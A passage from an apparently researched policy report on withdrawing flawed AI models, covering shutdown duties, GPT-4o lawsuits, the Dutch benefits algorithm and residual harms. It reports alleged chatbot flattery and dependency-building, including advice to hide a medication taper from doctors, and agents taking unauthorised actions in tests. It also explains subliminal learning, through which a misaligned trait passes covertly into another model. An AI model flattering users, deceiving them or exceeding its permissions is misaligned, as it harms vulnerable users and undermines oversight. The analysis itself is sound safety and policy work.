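| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches; up to 15 days for other serious incidents | Published July 2025; Commission enforcement of the underlying duties since 2 August 2026 |

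Early notice could help a government decide whether to act, but these deadlines would not have shortened most of the delays in cases like Grok's or GPT-4o's. California's deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, so the law does not penalise slow detection. It also covers only severe events, such as an injury caused by loss of control over a model. A flattering chatbot or a false news summary would probably not qualify. Publishers of weights may have little to report about downloaded copies.

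Developers have more follow-up duties under the EU code. They have to describe any corrective action, send an update every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that. A regulator could use those updates to spot a correction that has stalled.

### Arguments over a mandatory shutdown capability

The best reason to require a shutdown capability is that a company without one cannot obey a shutdown order. Apple probably had no remote switch for its news summaries and could not have added one to phones already sold without another update.

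The duty would be a small burden for many hosts, since some say they can already do most of what it would require. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, OpenAI cited its GPT-4o rollback as evidence that it can reverse a release worldwide. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it had tested a worldwide rollback that takes no more than 12 hours. A legal duty could let regulators test these companies' own claims, and it would also bind competitors that have not prepared.

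The main weakness of such a law is that it would not make a company decide to act sooner. If it required the capability without specifying when the company must use it, it would have changed nothing in Grok's case.

A universal switch also creates risks. A government could order a shutdown on weak evidence, or an attacker could seize the controls and cut off a service that hospitals or emergency services depend on. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but that would not have stopped an attacker. Requiring several people to approve a full shutdown would reduce these risks but slow the shutdown somewhat.

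Open-weight publishers are the hardest case for lawmakers. If the law required them to be able to shut down every copy, they could not legally publish weights, and researchers and small companies would lose models that they can inspect and keep. A duty limited to copies the developer controls, like the one in SB 1047, would mostly stop applying to publishers on the day they released the weights. Z.ai, for example, publishes the weights of many of its models, and its 12-hour rollback would not change copies that others have downloaded.

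Lawmakers could set different duties for different release modes. They could require hosts and device makers to keep a working switch and test it regularly. They could require publishers of weights to test for specified dangers before release and, if they later withdrew a model, to warn known users and give hosting sites the hashes of the withdrawn files. Some copies would still survive, so the tests before release would have to be stricter than those for a hosted model of similar ability.

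## Harms that persist after a flawed model is withdrawn

A regulator can order a provider to withdraw a model, but withdrawal cannot undo the harm the model has already caused. Some harms keep growing after the last copy stops running. For example, a family can go on paying a debt that a faulty system wrongly assigned to it after the system is shut down.

| What persists | Why withdrawal does not end it | What might help |
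|---|---|---|
| Injury to people | It has already happened | Treatment, compensation |
| Outputs in circulation | Copies no longer depend on the model | Removal by the people and sites that hold them |
| Decisions and code | Somebody has already acted on them | Finding and rechecking each one |
| Traits in other models | Another model has learned from the outputs | Testing and retraining that model |

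### Lawsuits over deaths and delusions linked to GPT-4o

The most serious claims of lasting harm concern GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in February 2026. Families and users have sued OpenAI, mostly in California, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged suicide or reinforced delusions. They argue that OpenAI designed it to make people dependent by having it remember personal details, imitate human empathy and tend to agree with users. Adam Raine's parents sued on 26 August 2025 over their 16-year-old son's suicide, and the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) includes claims of defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. No court is publicly known to have decided yet whether ChatGPT caused any of these harms.

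Most of the allegations are about GPT-4o in general rather than the flattering update that OpenAI rolled back, which was live for only about five days, from 24 to 29 April 2025. In a memorandum attached to San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote that eight early cases all involved GPT-4o and harms "in or after April 2025", a period that extends far beyond those five days.

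The dates in the table come from the lawsuits, as reported by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* and City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*.

| Person | Conversations at issue | Outcome | Timing |
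|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, 16 | From September 2024 | Suicide on 11 April 2025 | About two weeks before the flattering update |
| Alice Carrier, 24 | From January 2024 | Suicide on 2 July 2025 | Two months after the rollback |
| Stein-Erik Soelberg | Weeks before August 2025 | Killed his mother and himself in August 2025 | At least three months after the rollback |
| Bowen Wan, 31 | From January 2026 | Died about 12 February 2026 after stopping epilepsy medicine | More than nine months after the rollback |

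If these allegations are right, the dangerous behaviour was present in GPT-4o before and after the flattering update, and a faster rollback in April 2025 would not have prevented any of the four outcomes. Some of this behaviour may predate GPT-4o. Carrier's mother alleges that her daughter expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times, over a period that began four months before OpenAI launched the model.

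Wan's case is the most closely connected to the decision to keep GPT-4o available. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about reducing her medicine. Her parents allege that GPT-4o wrote a schedule that took her dose to zero in about 25 days and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. The New York Times reviewed her chat history, so the public evidence of what she and ChatGPT wrote is stronger than in a case known only from a complaint. The newspaper found that she had voiced concern about the reduction at least 158 times. The medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy, and her neurologist said he would not have considered taking her off the drug.

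She died a day before OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking, and said that the model was no longer available and that newer ones were better at recognising when someone needs urgent help. If the newer models are better at this, OpenAI's decision to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers in August 2025 may have left her with a more dangerous model than she would otherwise have used, though a newer model might have given her the same advice. Switching GPT-4o off on 29 January, when OpenAI announced its retirement, might not have saved her either, because she probably already had the schedule by then.

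### OpenAI's defence and the state of the cases

OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death. According to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it told the court that any harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". The Decoder reports that OpenAI accused the family of quoting selected chats and gave the court the full transcripts under seal. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the missing messages change the meaning of the quoted ones. OpenAI has a plausible reason for sealing the transcripts, since its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) notes that such cases involve private information that needs sensitive handling.

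OpenAI also disputes whether product liability law applies to ChatGPT. Under strict product liability, someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove that its maker was careless, but the rule traditionally covers products and not services. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The same article notes that a court in a case against Character.AI treated the chatbot as a product because the claims focused on its design. If OpenAI wins this argument, the plaintiffs could still try to prove negligence.

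OpenAI makes a similar argument in three lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It says that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

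The California cases have moved slowly. On 3 February 2026 a judge grouped 12 of them into one proceeding and paused them until another judge could take over. In August, almost a year after the Raines sued, the second judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In April a federal judge allowed a separate lawsuit by Soelberg's estate to continue alongside one by his mother's estate, but he ruled only that the two cases were different enough to run in parallel.

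New claims kept arriving after OpenAI retired GPT-4o. IBTimes UK counted at least 18 related lawsuits in the joint proceeding by June 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more private lawsuits followed on 14 October. In one, James Gates alleges that GPT-4o helped his wife poison him in 2025. Prosecutors had charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case for lack of evidence, so a civil court may have to decide both what happened and what part ChatGPT played.

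The lawsuits cannot show how often GPT-4o harmed people. Among ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, some will die by suicide or develop delusions whether or not a chatbot affects them. The families' lawyers also choose which cases to bring and which messages to quote. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on a legal blog, warns that the lawyers' memorandum is a partisan account. The memorandum also gives two different ages for one of the people who died. But many people who were harmed may never sue, so the number of cases is not an upper limit on how many there are.

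Retiring GPT-4o may not have ended this kind of harm. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) describes a suicide on 22 April 2026, more than two months after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT. The family alleges that ChatGPT steered Mathias from Stoic philosophy towards nihilism over three months. LBCI does not say which model he used. Some of the earliest conversations could have been with GPT-4o if he had a paid account, but the last ones were probably with a newer model.

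Nine US states have also sued, Florida in June and eight others on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, but also of collecting children's data without proper consent. A court could not reverse a death, though it could order changes to future products or award money.

### Answers, decisions and code already in use

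A model's outputs can continue to cause harm after the model is withdrawn. People can still share the sexualised images that Grok made before xAI restricted it, just as they can upload copies of a model that its publisher has removed. Someone who saved a medication schedule from a chatbot can also keep following it after the chatbot is gone.

Faulty code can stay in use long after the model that wrote it is withdrawn or fixed. When a fault on Anthropic's servers put errors into some of the code that Claude wrote in 2025, the company's rollback could not correct code that customers had already copied into their own programs. An obvious error usually stops a program from working, so a programmer soon finds it, but a subtle one, such as a missing security check, may remain for years.

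Faster withdrawal also does little to limit harm that a model completes before anyone detects it. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents finished taking unauthorised actions before their developer noticed, although the agents were being tested and were not released products.

Frimpong uses the term "AI debris" for the effects that remain in an institution after it stops using an AI system. There are six types:

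- lost public trust;
- responsibility for repairs that nobody has accepted;
- skills that staff lost while relying on the system;
- records that still contain its errors;
- routines that still assume its outputs;
- unrepaired harm to particular people.

Several of these harms can make one another worse. Suppose a fraud detector wrongly marks 1,000 people as high risk. The agency switches the detector off, but the marks stay in the agency's files. Officers who have lost the habit of judging cases for themselves may continue to trust the marks. If the agency trains a replacement on the same files, the new system may learn the same mistakes.

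After an organisation withdraws a flawed model, the remaining problems are in files, habits and people's lives, which engineers alone cannot repair. These problems differ from technical debt, the maintenance problems that build up when engineers take shortcuts in a working system, because engineers can fix technical debt by changing the system.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Frimpong's best-documented example is a self-learning algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims that might be fraudulent. The algorithm counted dual nationality as a risk factor and disproportionately flagged families with a migration background.

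A parliamentary inquiry found that the Dutch tax agency had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. The agency often made them repay tens of thousands of euros. Some went bankrupt, and youth-protection services took more than 1,600 children from affected families. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Government reports that year showed that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation, at least a year after the agency stopped using the algorithm.

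The figures do not show how much of this damage the algorithm caused. The inquiry examined the agency's conduct as a whole, and the agency chose to demand the money. But the case is good evidence that switching off a system does not repair the decisions an institution made with it. Each family needed its own review and payment, and removing the software faster would not have sped these up.

Frimpong's other example is much weaker. Between 2014 and 2017 Amazon developed a hiring tool that learned from ten years of mostly male hires and marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon abandoned the tool, although a reduced version reportedly stayed in limited use into 2018. Frimpong accepts that no independent evidence shows whether the tool changed how recruiters judged applicants afterwards. It may have had no lasting effect, especially since recruiters reportedly did not rely on its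 scores alone.

### A protocol for repairing what a system leaves behind

Frimpong proposes a 13-step protocol for retiring an AI system. An organisation would start by writing down what would trigger a withdrawal. When one happened, it would:

1. save the system's outputs, the decisions based on them and a copy of the data;
2. record what the system was for and how people actually used it;
3. review failures and near misses;
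4. check for lasting damage to records, routines, staff skills, public trust and particular people;
5. let people challenge past decisions and seek compensation;
6. name an officer responsible for the remaining risk;
7. make the repairs, tell the public and keep the lessons for future purchases.

This list combines some of Frimpong's steps. Saving the records comes first because much of the rest depends on it. For example, suppose a lender's model screens 200 applications a day and a faulty version runs for 30 days. If the lender logged which version screened each application, it has to recheck 6,000 decisions. If it knows only that the fault began sometime in the past year, it may have to recheck 73,000.

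The main difficulty with the protocol is that an organisation has to document its own failures and say who is responsible for them. A company facing a lawsuit has a strong reason not to do that, and one that did it voluntarily would be at a disadvantage to competitors that did not. Frimpong concedes this and expects the protocol to work only if regulators or large customers require it and organisations that report honestly get some legal protection. Aviation has similar protections for people who report mistakes.

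That protection would need limits. Engineers might write more candidly if a company could keep its incident review out of court, but an injured person might lose the best evidence of what the company knew. A law could protect the engineers' opinions about the cause while leaving the logs and original outputs available to both sides.

The protocol also suits an agency or lender better than the developer of a general chatbot. A lender knows which applicants it rejected, but OpenAI cannot know what hundreds of millions of people did with ChatGPT's answers. A developer could still tell users that a faulty version had answered them on certain dates and advise them to check anything important. This would take little effort and might reach someone still following bad advice.

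### Traits passed to other models

Developers often train a model, called the student, on answers written by another model, the teacher. If the teacher flatters people in those answers, the student can learn to flatter them too. Developers can reduce this risk by deleting the flattering answers before training.

A withdrawn model's flaws may persist in other models trained on its outputs, even if the visibly flawed outputs are deleted. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as owls, and then had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers. They then trained a student model, which was the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the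 time afterwards.

Cloud and colleagues also tested a more dangerous trait, using a teacher that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the teacher's lists before training a student on them. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with none for the original model and under 1% for students of normal teachers.

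The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A simplified model helps explain why. Suppose a model multiplies each part of its input x by a weight and adds the results, giving the output w·x. The student starts with weights W, and the teacher has W + t, where t is the change that produced the trait. Their outputs differ by t·x. A small training step that reduces this difference changes the student's weights by a small positive multiple of (t·x)x. The student's movement in the direction of t is therefore proportional to (t·x)², which is never negative. So whatever the input is about, imitating the teacher moves the student towards the trait or leaves it where it was.

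If the student starts from different weights, V, the outputs differ by (W + t − V)·x. The movement towards t is then proportional to that difference multiplied by t·x, which can be negative, so the student may move away from the trait as easily as towards it. Real models are far more complicated, but Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result for a single small training step when both models share a starting point.

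*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the original experiments found the effect in OpenAI's models and a Qwen model, and that Schrodi and colleagues later found it in a small Gemma 3 model. But the paper argues that the effect comes from LoRA, the add-on method behind Apple's adapters. If so, developers who retrain all of a model's weights may have much less to worry about, but the risk would remain for many fine-tuned models because LoRA is cheap and popular. The paper could not settle the question for OpenAI's models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

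There is no public evidence that a withdrawn product has passed on a fault in this hidden way. This would most likely happen inside a single company, if a developer rolled back a faulty update and later trained the restored version on the faulty version's answers, because both versions share the same base model. The developer could avoid the problem by recording which version wrote each piece of training data and excluding everything from the faulty one, including answers that look harmless. It could not reliably exclude answers that users had posted online, because those are rarely labelled with the version that wrote them.
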